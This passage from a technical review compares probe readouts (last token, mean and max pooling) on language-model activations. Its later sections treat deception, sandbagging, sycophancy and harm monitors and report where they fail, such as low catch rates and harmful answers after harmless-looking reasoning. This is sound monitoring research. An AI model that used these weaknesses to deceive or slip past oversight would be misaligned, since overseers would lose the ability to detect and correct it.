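Marks and Tegmark didn't test mean pooling, but their statements would probably put it at a disadvantage. If each word of "The city of Chicago is in Canada." is one token, only the last two of the eight states can encode whether the statement is true. By the earlier dilution calculation, the mean would need at least three such states to outperform a single state that carries the full signal.

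### Sentiment at commas and full stops

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, studied GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They fitted a sentiment direction to the states at adjectives in template film reviews, such as "I thought this movie was horrible, I hated it." The final position attends directly to the emotional words, but it also attends to neutral tokens in between, such as commas, full stops and the word "movie", where the models collect sentiment.

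One experiment used stories about two people, one who loves parties and one who hates them. Each story ends with words such as "John feels very", and the team compared the model's scores for "excited" and "nervous" as the next word. They replaced information at chosen tokens with information from a story with the opposite preferences, keeping the attention weights fixed so that the model couldn't compensate by attending elsewhere. Replacing whole phrases such as "John hates parties," reduced the gap between the two scores by 75%. Replacing only the words in these phrases reduced it by 38%, and only the commas by 37%.

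Punctuation mattered more as the distance to the end of the story grew. Replacing the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of replacing the words before them when no extra text followed the phrases, and 1.15 times the effect when 22 irrelevant tokens followed them.

Tigges and colleagues then tested real one-sentence film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They kept reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8B classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. The table shows the effect of removing information from the hidden states. The score gap is the difference between the model's scores for "Positive" and "Negative".

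| Information removed | Fall in score gap | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment direction, all tokens | 71% | 38 points |
| Sentiment direction, commas only | 18% | 18 points |
| Whole state at commas, replaced by an average | 17% | 19 points |
| Random directions, all tokens | under 1% | under 1 point |

The paper's conclusion that commas carry nearly half of the effect of the sentiment direction holds for accuracy (18 of 38 points), but they carry only a quarter of the effect on the score gap. Accuracy changes only when a review crosses the boundary between positive and negative, so it can exaggerate a small shift if many reviews are close to that boundary. The commas clearly matter by both measures, even though many of them don't come at the end of an emotional phrase.

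*The Geometry of Truth* cites this work for the same tendency of models to summarise a clause at its closing punctuation. A one-sentence statement ends at that punctuation, so a last-token readout captures the summary directly. A long review has many clauses and may contain many such summaries. Mean pooling includes all of them, but they reach the final token's state only through attention.

More recent work questions whether one direction is enough to represent sentiment. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) compares positive and negative descriptions of the same event, varying how they express the sentiment to see whether this changes the representation. If it does, averaging over a review's tokens would mix several kinds of sentiment signal, and a probe with a single direction could lose some of them.

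### The direct comparison

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* tested truth and sentiment with the same models and methods. The models were LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it, and all probes used a layer a little before the middle. Each truth text was a TruthfulQA question followed by one of the dataset's 5,882 true or false answers. The sentiment texts were the first 120 words of 2,000 Yelp reviews, half positive and half negative.

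The study calculated each probe's direction from the formula

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average vectors of the two classes, and $\Sigma_W$ describes how vectors vary within a class. With a very large $\lambda$, the direction is the difference between the averages. A smaller $\lambda$ makes the probe rely less on components that vary a lot within each class. For mean pooling, the study recalculated the averages and $\Sigma_W$ from the pooled vectors.

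The study used half of the data to fit the directions, a quarter to choose $\lambda$ for each readout, and the last quarter to compare the readouts. It kept all answers to a question in the same part, so no probe was tested on a question used to fit it or to choose $\lambda$. To estimate uncertainty, the study used a paired bootstrap, resampling the test questions or reviews 1,000 times and comparing the readouts on the same sample each time.

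The table gives the last token's AUROC and the change in AUROC when the study used another readout, with 95% intervals. The maximum readout applies the last-token direction to every token and keeps the highest score. An asterisk marks a change that remains significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

| Concept and model | Last token | Mean pooling | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, LLaMA | 0.957 | −0.016 [−0.026, −0.007]* | −0.051 [−0.066, −0.036]* |
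| Truth, Qwen | 0.957 | −0.007 [−0.015, +0.001] | −0.092 [−0.114, −0.073]* |
| Truth, Gemma | 0.969 | −0.013 [−0.023, −0.005]* | −0.101 [−0.126, −0.078]* |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 0.983 | +0.006 [−0.001, +0.015] | −0.043 [−0.063, −0.025]* |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.968 | +0.015 [+0.003, +0.029] | −0.078 [−0.106, −0.050]* |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 0.982 | +0.009 [+0.001, +0.019] | −0.054 [−0.076, −0.034]* |

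For truth, mean pooling scores lower than the last token in all three models, and significantly so in two. For sentiment, it scores higher in all three, but never significantly. The differences in AUROC are small, partly because the scores are already close to 1, but the relative changes in error rate are larger. In Qwen, switching from the last token to the mean lowers the share of review pairs that the sentiment probe ranks wrongly from 3.2% to 1.7%. In LLaMA, the same switch raises the share of answer pairs that the truth probe ranks wrongly from 4.3% to 5.9%.

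Two of the sentiment intervals exclude zero, but the study made 18 comparisons, and some of those could look significant by chance. It used Holm's correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/18, the next with 0.05/17 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. At least four comparisons remain when the procedure stops, so the threshold at that point is at most 0.05/4, or 0.0125. Qwen's interval implies a p-value of roughly 0.02, which is above that threshold.

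All three sentiment differences are positive, which is some evidence for mean pooling. But the models processed the same reviews, so an unusual sample could favour mean pooling in all three. Testing the average difference across the models would have been more likely to detect a small, consistent gain.

### Refitting the direction for each readout

The maximum may perform poorly only because it reuses the last token's direction. Such a direction can fail at other tokens even if their states contain the same information.

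Suppose a text has two tokens, and each hidden state has two components. Let $s$ be 1 for a true text and −1 for a false one. Let $u$ be 3 or −3 equally often, depending on the topic. The hidden state is $(s+u,\ 3u)$ at the first token and $(s+u,\ u)$ at the last. A probe with the direction (1, −1) subtracts the second component from the first. This removes the topic at the last token and leaves $s$, but at the first token it gives $s-2u$, which depends more on topic than on truth.

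| Readout | Direction | Score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | (1, −1), fitted there | $s$ | 1.00 |
| Maximum | (1, −1), from the last token | $s$ or $s+6$ | 0.75 |
| Mean pooling | (1, −1), from the last token | $s-u$ | 0.75 |
| Mean pooling | (1, −½), fitted to the mean | $s$ | 1.00 |

Here, mean pooling works perfectly with a direction fitted to the mean-pooled activations, but poorly with one fitted to the last token. Someone who fitted only the last-token direction would wrongly conclude that averaging had destroyed the information.

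The maximum also tends to increase with the number of tokens, even if none contains a signal. With independent, normally distributed noise, the highest of 20 scores is on average 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 200 is 2.7 above it. A long negative review can therefore score higher than a short positive one. In the study, fitting the direction to the mean-pooled states and then taking the maximum over tokens never beat the last token either, but the direction was still fitted to different vectors from those it scored.

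A direction fitted at one token position sometimes works at others. Tigges and colleagues fitted their sentiment direction to adjectives in template reviews, and removing it at commas in real reviews still lowered accuracy. This may be why the maximum lost somewhat less on sentiment (0.058 on average) than on truth (0.081). Still, a direction that works reasonably well at several positions is unlikely to be the best one for each.

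A fair comparison also requires choosing $\lambda$ and the layer separately for each readout. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* chose $\lambda$ separately but used the same layer for all readouts. It tested ten depths with the last token and found that its chosen layer was close to the best. It did not repeat this test with the mean, so the mean's small deficit on truth might shrink at another layer.

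### Concentrated and spread-out concepts

The study suggests that sentiment is spread over a whole review, which may be why averaging doesn't make the probe worse. If a concept is concentrated at one position, a probe should work better there than on the average. This explanation is plausible, but the truth results don't fit its simplest version, in which only the end of an answer carries information about truth.

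LLaMA's last-token AUROC was 0.957. For a ten-token answer, the earlier dilution calculation, which assumes independent noise, gives a mean-pooled AUROC of 0.71 if only one state carries the signal and 0.86 if two do. The study measured 0.941, which would require about three of the ten states, or more if the noise in neighbouring states is correlated, as it probably is. The truth of a TruthfulQA answer therefore seems to be detectable before its final token.

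Whether a concept is concentrated in a few tokens depends on the text as well as on the concept. If someone asks whether a myth is true, an answer that begins with "No" may reveal its truth value at the first word. "The city of Chicago is in Canada" reveals its truth value only at the last word, so it is much less suited to averaging, even though both texts call for a truth probe.

TruthfulQA answers are also usually much shorter than the reviews used for sentiment, and the study averages only the answer's tokens. It cuts reviews off after 120 words, so the last token of a longer review can fall mid-sentence. That could weaken the last-token readout for sentiment without affecting the mean much. A better test would use short, complete sentences for both concepts, then longer texts for both, and fit a separate probe at each position to see where the signal appears.

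### Rhetorical questions

Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, trained probes on Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B to separate rhetorical questions from requests for information. They used two datasets. One has 4,997 questions from Twitter, each preceded by a tweet that gives context, and its inputs average 39 tokens. The other has 971 questions from Reddit, which the main experiments present within their original paragraphs, and its inputs average 59 tokens.

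Mean pooling brought no gain here. When the direction was the difference between class averages, the two readouts had similar AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.65 in early layers, but the last token generally did better in later ones, reaching about 0.8. Logistic regression and a similar trained classifier reached 0.85 to 0.9 with the last token on Twitter and 0.8 to 0.85 on Reddit. Mean pooling did no better with these classifiers, and on Reddit its scores varied much more from layer to layer.

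The early-layer results are consistent with the causal mask's effect on the last token. The mean includes every token in the text at every layer, while the last token's representation takes several layers to gather information from the others. Comparing the two readouts at a single early layer could therefore make mean pooling look more competitive than it is at the best layer.

Yao and colleagues also tried averaging only the last five or ten tokens, or only the question's tokens. On the Twitter data, these averages were often about as good as the last token and sometimes slightly better in the middle layers. We would expect this from dilution, since the question comes at the end and the full average also includes an earlier tweet.

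On the Reddit data, averaging only the question's tokens often did worse than using the last token, which is harder to explain if the signal is concentrated in the question. The causal mask may be the reason, because it stops the question's tokens from attending to later text that the last token can use. For example, a writer might ask "Who would ever agree with this?" and then answer it, which makes clear that the question was rhetorical. Removing the text after the question would test this explanation directly, but the study didn't do this.

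The Reddit training set has only 384 examples, so some of the variation between layers may be noise. Before fitting the probes, the team reduced every vector to the 64 directions in which the data vary most. They checked that this hardly changed the results for the difference between averages, but they didn't check the trained classifiers, which can use small components that the reduction removes. The reduction could have removed more information from the mean-pooled vectors than from the last-token vectors.

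Rhetorical questions also don't seem to be a single concept that is best read from one position. Probes trained on the two datasets ranked the same texts quite differently, and their sets of highest-scoring examples often overlapped by less than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some probes responded to a rhetorical stance developed over a long argument, and others to the wording of a short question. The best readout could differ between these cases even though the label is the same.

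### Environmental, social and governance content

*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* controls better for differences between texts. It uses 2,000 sentences for each of its three topics, and 1,000 of these are shared by all three topics but labelled separately for each. The next table gives accuracy in percent for the three models with the clearest comparison. Unlike in the truth study, the maximum here is taken component by component and has its own fitted probe.

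| Model | Environmental, last | Environmental, mean | Environmental, maximum | Social, last | Social, mean | Social, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.5 | 94.4 | 94.7 | 90.4 | 91.2 | 92.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.1 | 94.2 | 95.0 | 90.3 | 91.1 | 92.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 94.3 | 94.0 | 94.5 | 90.5 | 91.7 | 92.0 |

On social content, the maximum is best and the last token worst in all three models. This is consistent with a few words being enough to reveal the concept, because the maximum preserves a strong signal at any position. On environmental content, the last token has a weak overall lead, but the maximum is slightly better in two of these three models. The margins are small and each score is uncertain by about one point in either direction, so the environmental results don't show a clear preference.

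The researchers in this study put each sentence into a prompt and used the last token of the prompt, not of the sentence. The prompt usually ends with a question about the topic, such as whether the text describes how a company treats its workforce. That token's state therefore helps predict an answer, much as it does when a researcher adds a question before probing for truth.

In a separate test on governance with Gemma-4-31B, the last token's accuracy ranged from 83.0% with the bare sentence to 87.8% with the best of seven prompts, while the mean's accuracy stayed between 85.4% and 87.0%. The mean was therefore at least 2.4 points better with the bare sentence, and the last token at least 0.8 points better with the best prompt. Neither lead is certain with only 500 test sentences, but the prompt seems to affect which readout is more accurate even when the concept, model and sentences stay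 the same.

The prompts also differ between topics and, for Gemma-4-31B on governance, between readouts. Sharing sentences therefore doesn't fully isolate the effect of the concept. Part of the difference between environmental and social content could come from how well each prompt describes its topic.

Mean pooling had a clearer advantage at measuring how much of a text concerned a topic. The researchers built ten-sentence paragraphs containing zero to ten sentences about the environment, and scored them with probes trained on single sentences. The table shows the rank correlation between the score and the number of environmental sentences.

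| Model | Last token | Mean pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.74 | 0.90 |

The prompt is a question about whether the text contains environmental content, so one such sentence makes the answer yes. Further environmental sentences may then change the final state very little, but each one adds more environmental states to the average. The gap remains when paragraphs with no environmental sentences or ten are excluded, at 0.62 against 0.86 in Llama-3.1-8B. However, the paragraphs are artificial, with sentences drawn from different places in the dataset. The final state might reflect the topic of a real report about a company's emissions more clearly than that of ten unrelated sentences.

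## Which positions should be read when the model wrote the text?

The best position to read for a short factual answer seems to be the end of the answer itself, which may come well before the last token. Pooled readouts have usually done better than a single token for long reasoning and for behaviour that runs through a whole response. Probing for truth is easier on supplied statements, because a researcher can end each statement where its claim ends, but a model's own text may add background, repeat itself or break off at a length limit.

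### Same states, different endings

The hidden states don't depend on who chose the tokens. Because of the causal mask, a model computes the same states when it writes a response as when it later processes the same transcript, apart from rounding errors. This holds only if the transcript includes the original prompt and all template markers.

"The last generated token" is still ambiguous, because it can mean the EOS token or the token before it. A model generates each token from the state at the previous position. When it generates the EOS token, the software normally stops without processing that token, so the last available state is at the final word or full stop. Someone who later runs the saved transcript through the model with the EOS token included gets one more state. A probe trained on that extra state would have to read the state at a word or full stop during generation.

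Suppose a model is asked for Australia's capital and answers, "The capital is Sydney. It is a coastal city with a famous opera house." The model has made the error by the end of the word "Sydney", and the second sentence is true of that city. The final position can still attend to the error, but its state mainly helps predict what follows a description of Sydney. Mean pooling averages in many states from the accurate second sentence.

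### The exact answer and the end of the first sentence

Researchers in hallucination detection train probes to tell a model's wrong answers from its correct ones. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier comparison of such probes in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2025). The earlier paper tested probes at the last token of the prompt, the last generated token and the "exact answer" token, which would be "Sydney" in the example. Probes at the exact answer token worked best.

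The last prompt token comes before the answer, so its state is the same for every answer the model might give to that question. A probe on that state can estimate how likely the model is to answer correctly, but it can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

Finding the exact answer token is harder than reading it. Searching the text for the reference answer works only when the model was right, because a wrong answer contains no match. A second language model can mark the answer instead, but this requires extra computation.

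Wang, Cao and colleagues use a substitute that takes less computation, the last token of the first sentence. They find where the sentence ends by looking for the first full stop that isn't part of a decimal number, an abbreviation or an initial. They tested this on five question-answering datasets, each with about 7,400 to 10,000 test questions, using a small neural network as the probe. The table gives AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct.

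| Dataset | Llama, last token | Llama, first sentence | Mistral, last token | Mistral, first sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.671 | 0.858 | 0.847 | 0.850 |
| SQuAD | 0.638 | 0.890 | 0.868 | 0.877 |
| HotpotQA | 0.781 | 0.829 | 0.798 | 0.815 |
| TriviaQA | 0.752 | 0.878 | 0.850 | 0.881 |
| PsiLoQA | 0.786 | 0.921 | 0.903 | 0.921 |
| Average | 0.725 | 0.875 | 0.853 | 0.869 |

The gain is large in Llama and small in Mistral because the two models end their answers differently. Mistral usually stops after one sentence, so the end of the first sentence is often also the last token. Llama often continues until it reaches the 30-token limit. In response to a question about where in Missouri a radio station is, Llama's answer names the Ozark Mountains three times and breaks off at the word "of", which is the last token. At the end of the first sentence, the two models score almost the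 same, so Llama's low last-token scores don't mean that its states lack the information.

Wang, Cao and colleagues choose a layer for each position, so the layer differs too. Their method estimates how many dimensions the states at each layer effectively occupy, and picks the first layer where this number peaks. But the position matters however they choose the layer, since Llama's average also rose, by 0.08 to 0.17, with six other selection rules.

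Part of the gain is unrelated to hidden states. Predictive entropy uses only the probabilities of sampled answers, yet it also improved in Llama, from 0.58 to 0.76, when the team cut those answers after the first sentence. The extra text evidently makes errors harder for several methods to detect. It can also make the labels ambiguous. When asked whether two film directors had the same nationality, Llama began with "No" and ended with "So the answer is yes", so the first sentence and the whole answer would need opposite labels.

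The rule depends on the prompt, which asks for an answer "as briefly as possible". If a response opened with "That's an interesting question.", the probe would read a position before the answer. Wang, Cao and colleagues compared only these two positions, so the results don't show whether averaging the first sentence would work better than either.

### Deception, high stakes and sycophancy

Some properties, such as deception, have no exact answer token. Any sentence in a response can be deceptive, and an instruction to deceive applies to the whole response. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, therefore scored every token of a response and averaged the scores. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and tested them on transcripts of models concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming in safety evaluations.

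*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* reuses this design on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In each training pair, one system prompt tells the assistant to be honest and the other tells it to be deceptive. The assistant then begins the same true statement in both cases, but the text is cut off five words before the end, so the statement could still be completed truthfully or falsely. The study also trained probes for high-stakes situations and for sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false claim.

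It tested them on four datasets that differ from the training data. The texts come from the datasets, not the probed model, so the results are evidence more about responses in general than about a model's own writing. The learned attention readout gives each token a trained weight. Scores are AUROC.

| Test set | Logistic regression, last | Logistic regression, mean | Learned attention | Difference of averages, last | Difference of averages, mean |
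|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, AI Liar | 0.818 | 0.974 | 0.989 | 0.959 | 0.992 |
| Deception, Roleplaying | 0.554 | 0.706 | 0.657 | 0.669 | 0.654 |
| High stakes, conversations | 0.686 | 0.774 | 0.755 | 0.687 | 0.737 |
| Sycophancy, arithmetic | 0.847 | 0.825 | 0.861 | 0.879 | 0.802 |

In AI Liar, an honest and a deceptive example contain the same answer, and only the system prompt makes one of them a lie. Any difference between their states must come from attention to that prompt. Most readouts detect that difference almost perfectly, but the set has only 54 examples. In Roleplaying, the answers differ, and all five probes do much worse.

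In the deception results, the mean does better than the last token with logistic regression, but on Roleplaying the last token is slightly ahead when the direction is the difference of averages. The training data may explain why logistic regression does so badly at the last token. Each training response stops mid-sentence, for example at "as" in "The planet Pluto was reclassified as", whereas the test responses are complete. The last-token probe is therefore trained at one kind of position and tested at another, while the mean covers many positions in both training and testing.

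For high stakes, the mean is better with either type of probe. The test texts are conversations, and any turn can reveal that a situation is dangerous.

For sycophancy the order reverses, and the last token does better than the mean because of the reply template. The replies follow a pattern such as "I believe the city of Bishkek is in Germany", so the sycophantic and the honest reply share all their words until the last few. Averaging dilutes the difference, as it would for a short statement whose truth depends on its last word. The last token does better even though the study chose its layers with a mean-pooled probe, which if anything favours the mean. The probe may partly detect a word repeated from the user's claim instead of the sycophancy. The study didn't rule this out, because it didn't test the probe separately on users whose claims were true.

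Learned attention always scores within 0.05 of the best score, so it may be a reasonable choice when nobody knows where the signal is. In one sycophantic reply, it put 0.38 of its weight on the repeated answer.

The probes would also be less useful as alarms than these AUROCs suggest. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of honest Roleplaying responses, logistic regression catches 7.8% of the deceptive ones with the mean and 1.1% with the last token. No probe catches more than 7.3% on the conversations. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* cites a much higher Roleplaying AUROC, 0.964, for Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe on the 70B model. Model size is a plausible reason for the difference, but no experiment varied size alone.

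### Reading while the model is still writing

A researcher can read any position in a finished response. A monitor that runs during generation has only the tokens so far, so its "last token" is the current one and changes at every step. If the monitor has to stop the model before the answer ends, it also can't wait for a token that marks the end.

A monitor can maintain the mean without storing earlier states. If $m_{t-1}$ is the mean of the first $t-1$ states, the next one is

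$$m_t = m_{t-1} + \frac{h_t - m_{t-1}}{t}$$

For a linear probe, the same update works on the scores, so the monitor has to store only the current average score and the number of tokens. With token scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, the running mean is 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 after each token. The position-weighted mean uses $2/(t+1)$ in place of $1/t$, which gives 0.2, 0.33 and 0.62.

The factor $1/t$ makes the running mean steady but slow to change. If every token scores 0 for the first 400 tokens and 1 afterwards, the plain mean takes another 400 tokens to reach 0.5, and the position-weighted mean takes 166. Reading only the current token detects the change at once, but would also react to a single misleading token. A running maximum rises immediately and never falls, so one false alarm lasts for the rest of the text.

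### Probe trajectories in long reasoning

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before their response, which gives a monitor time to act. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from the prompt and the reasoning whether the response would be harmful. They call a probe's sequence of scores across the tokens its trajectory.

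The last-token probe's score, a probability between 0 and 1, moved by 0.26 on average from one token to the next. A monitor could therefore give opposite results depending on which token it stopped at. The mean-pooled score changed smoothly, and by less and less as the text grew, as the update formula predicts.

The maximum readout was also stable. A small neural network transforms each state, and the readout keeps the highest value so far of each component. These values never decrease, but the probe can give some of them negative weights, so its score can still fall, unlike a running maximum over scores.

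Averaged over seven models (4 to 32 billion parameters) and four kinds of training data, the AUROC was 72.0 out of 100 for the last token, 91.3 for the mean and 92.5 for the maximum. The last token scored lowest in all 28 combinations of model and training data. The next table shows the published scores for each kind of training data, averaged over the seven models.

| Training data | Last token | Mean pooling | Maximum |
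|---|---|---|---|
| Text in a template that asks about harm | 70.5 | 93.1 | 92.1 |
| The same, with responses only | 53.3 | 84.4 | 87.8 |
| Messages without the question | 78.7 | 92.4 | 94.0 |
| The model's own prompts and reasoning | 85.5 | 95.4 | 96.0 |

The last-token probe's deficit depends heavily on its training data. With the first three kinds of data, the probe is trained at the end of a template or message but applied at the end of a chain of thought. With the response-only template, Qwen3-32B's last-token probe scored 35.3, so it tended to rank harmless cases above harmful ones. If the last token simply lacked the information, the score would be about 50, so the learned direction must have failed to transfer.

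When the probes train on the model's own reasoning, this mismatch largely disappears, and the last token's deficit falls to about 10 points. The deficit also varies between models. In Qwen3-14B, the last token scores 93.4 and the mean 97.4, while in the larger Gemma-4 model they score 71.2 and 92.6. Pooling therefore does better here, but by less than the overall gap of about 20 points suggests.

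Chrabąszcz and colleagues conclude that the important choice is whether to pool. Max pooling scored higher than mean pooling in 18 of the 28 combinations, and its average across all 28 was 1.1 points higher. With the first kind of training data, though, it scored about 9 points lower than mean pooling in both Gemma-4 models.

They also trained classifiers on features of the trajectories, such as trend and variability, to find out how much of the reasoning a monitor needs. For errors in mathematics, the first 5% of the reasoning was enough to nearly match the best score, but predictions of harm kept improving as the reasoning continued. The hardest cases were harmful responses that followed harmless-looking reasoning. With thresholds set for a 5% false-positive rate, the maximum probe and the trajectory classifier each caught only about 40% of these.

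### Forecasts and signal across positions

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* claims that pooling recovers signal that no single position retains, but it doesn't test this on forecasts, because its main experiment has no single-token probe for comparison.

That experiment used a version of Qwen3-8B trained to answer questions about future events from news articles. The probes predicted whether each forecast would prove correct. Each probe pooled the text up to one of seven points, from the opening of the reasoning to its end.

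Probes that read only as far as the end of the prompt reached an AUROC of about 0.76. Every attempt at a question has the same prompt, so these probes can only rank questions by how likely the model is to answer them correctly. The team's final probe, which reads late in the reasoning, scored 0.756. The paper describes ranking as improving over the course of the reasoning, but these two figures suggest that the improvement is small.

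The chosen probe ranked answers about as well as the model's stated confidence (0.758) but was better calibrated. Its probabilities differed from the actual success rates by 0.044 on average, compared with 0.093 for the stated confidence.

This probe uses covariance pooling, which averages products of components instead of the components. Suppose one text has the states (1, 1) and (0, 0), and another has (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both have the mean (0.5, 0.5), so mean pooling can't distinguish them. The average product of the two components is 0.5 in the first text and 0 in the second, so covariance pooling shows whether two features occur at the same token. No single state shows this for the whole text.

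In a separate test on mathematics, last-token probes did best on the validation data for both versions of Qwen3-8B. They scored 0.894 and 0.929 on competition problems, compared with 0.752 and 0.865 for the best confidence measure that didn't use a probe. The probes read the text up to just before the final boxed answer, where the last token's state has to help predict that answer. This makes it a better-chosen position than the point where a response happens to end.

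Pooling over reasoning can also pick up a drafted answer, which is simpler than an internal estimate, and GLM-4.7-Flash often wrote such drafts in its reasoning. On the 423 attempts with no draft and a usable stated confidence, the probe's lead over the stated confidence was 0.055 (95% interval −0.006 to 0.111).

### What "The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle" measures

Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, also found that averaging works better than any single token. They measured whether a language model's vectors group examples in the same way as vectors from another source, such as images. Despite its title, the paper does not include a truth probe.

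In the main experiment, Qwen3-14B received 1,024 image captions, each with an instruction to imagine the scene, and wrote 128 tokens about each one. It didn't receive the images. A vision model, DINOv2, turned the images into vectors separately. Let $K_{ij}$ be the similarity of the language model's vectors for captions $i$ and $j$, and $L_{ij}$ the similarity of the two images. After centring both tables to give $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$, the basic form of the measure is

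$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\tilde K_{ij}\tilde L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\tilde K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\tilde L_{ij}^2}}$$

The paper uses a version with a correction for sample bias. Alignment is high if captions of similar-looking images have similar vectors.

Alignment rose as more generated tokens were averaged, until it exceeded that of every individual token, including the last. The last token was the 128th, wherever that fell in a sentence. But mixtures of vectors from the beginning, middle and end of the text also did better than any one part, so the arbitrary cutoff can't fully explain the average's advantage.

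Averaging over the generated tokens gave an alignment of 0.410, while averaging over the prompt's tokens gave 0.184. Both figures use mean pooling, so they don't compare the mean with the last token. Within the prompt, averaging was no better than reading a late token, as one would expect from the causal mask. Every generated token comes after the complete caption and can attend to all of it.

The team found that mixing had similar benefits on mathematics and science problems, where the comparison vectors came from reference solutions. They take this as evidence that averaging captures structure related to correctness. But two geometry problems may have similar solutions whether or not the model solves either of them, so high alignment could reflect a problem's subject rather than the answer's accuracy.

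According to the paper, Qwen3-14B typically begins with a general preamble and a repetition of the prompt, then recalls relevant facts before describing the scene. A probe at the end of the first sentence would therefore often read the preamble.

It also matters which model wrote the text. When Qwen3-14B processed descriptions written by OLMo3-7B-Think, alignment rose as the average included more tokens, then fell. Wang, Isola and Cheung suggest that it fell because errors in the later text conflicted with what Qwen3-14B had learned. For example, OLMo3 placed a Dublin power station in Canada. OLMo3's vectors had higher alignment for Qwen3's text than for its own, which supports the idea that the quality of the text matters more than which model wrote it.

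## Where should a probe for harmful content read?

For a short request, reading from the last token of the prompt seems to work better than reading from the mean. But that token can belong to the request or to the chat template, and probes at the two positions measure different things. In conversations, the last token tends to do worse, and in very long prompts, the mean can retain almost no signal from a harmful request. The most dependable readout for these long prompts averages scores over short windows of text and takes the highest average.

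### Positions in a chat prompt

Suppose a user asks a chat model, "How do I kill the lights in my room?" Llama-2's chat template adds one closing marker after the request. The Llama-3 and Qwen2 templates add an end-of-turn marker and then a short header that marks the start of the assistant's reply. A probe can read the model's hidden state at any of these tokens.

| Position | What the state can depend on | What usually comes next |
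|---|---|---|
| First word, "How" | Any text before the request, and "How" | The second word |
| Final token of the request, "?" | The whole request | A template marker |
| Final token of the template | The whole request and the markers after it | The first word of the reply |

The question mark at the end of the request and the last token of the template both have access to the whole request, but they are used to predict different tokens. The state at the last template token has to determine whether the reply starts with something like "Sorry" or with an answer. The token after the question mark is nearly the same for every request, so predicting it takes little information about the request. That information is still useful at the question mark, because the template tokens attend to that position in the lower layers.

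As with a question placed after a statement, software can read the states before and after the markers in one pass and compare them.

### Harmfulness and refusal

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the two positions in chat versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B. These models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so a state that predicts refusal looks much like one that encodes harm. To distinguish harm from refusal, the team collected harmful requests that the models answered and harmless ones that they refused. Llama-3, for example, refused "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?", a harmless question about finance.

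At each position and layer, they averaged the states of harmful requests that the model refused, and separately those of harmless requests that it accepted. They then scored the wrongly handled requests by

$$s(h) = \cos(h,\ \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h,\ \mu_{\text{accepted harmless}})$$

A positive score means the state is closer to the refused harmful requests. The next table gives the usual sign of the average score.

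| Request | End of request | End of template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model accepted it | Positive | Negative |
| Harmless, but the model refused it | Negative | Positive |

The states at the end of the request group mainly by harm, while those at the end of the template group mainly by whether the model will refuse, though in Llama-2 this pattern appears only in later layers. Zhao and colleagues also tested the neighbouring tokens, and only the request's final token showed the pattern expected of harm in all three models.

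A probe that reads "the last token" may therefore detect either harm or refusal, and an ordinary test can't distinguish the two. Suppose a model refuses 96 of 100 harmful requests and 4 of 100 harmless ones. A probe that perfectly detects refusal would classify 96% of the requests correctly. But it would miss the four harmful requests that the model will answer, where a monitor is most needed.

The tests at the two positions apparently used different sets of accepted harmful requests, which weakens the comparison. Models accept few clearly harmful requests with the full template, so the team added requests from categories that models often accept, and these may look milder. A second analysis, of Llama-2, avoids this problem by scoring the same requests at both positions. In that analysis, refused harmless requests had clearly negative harmfulness scores, and many accepted harmful ones had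 positive scores.

Removing the template's closing markers lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests from 100% to 85.3% in Llama-2, from 96% to 58.9% in Llama-3 and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2. Zhao and colleagues infer that the refusal signal may form only at those markers. Alternatively, a model without the markers may sometimes continue the user's message instead of replying. Their measure detects refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so it would count such a continuation as acceptance.

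They also tested whether the two directions affect the model's judgement. After a harmless request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to the hidden states moved the answer towards "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". This supports the distinction, but the two interventions changed different tokens. They added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to all tokens because adding it to the request's tokens alone had little effect. In a fairer test, they added directions from several positions to the same tokens. In Qwen2 and Llama-3, the direction from the end of the request had the strongest effect.

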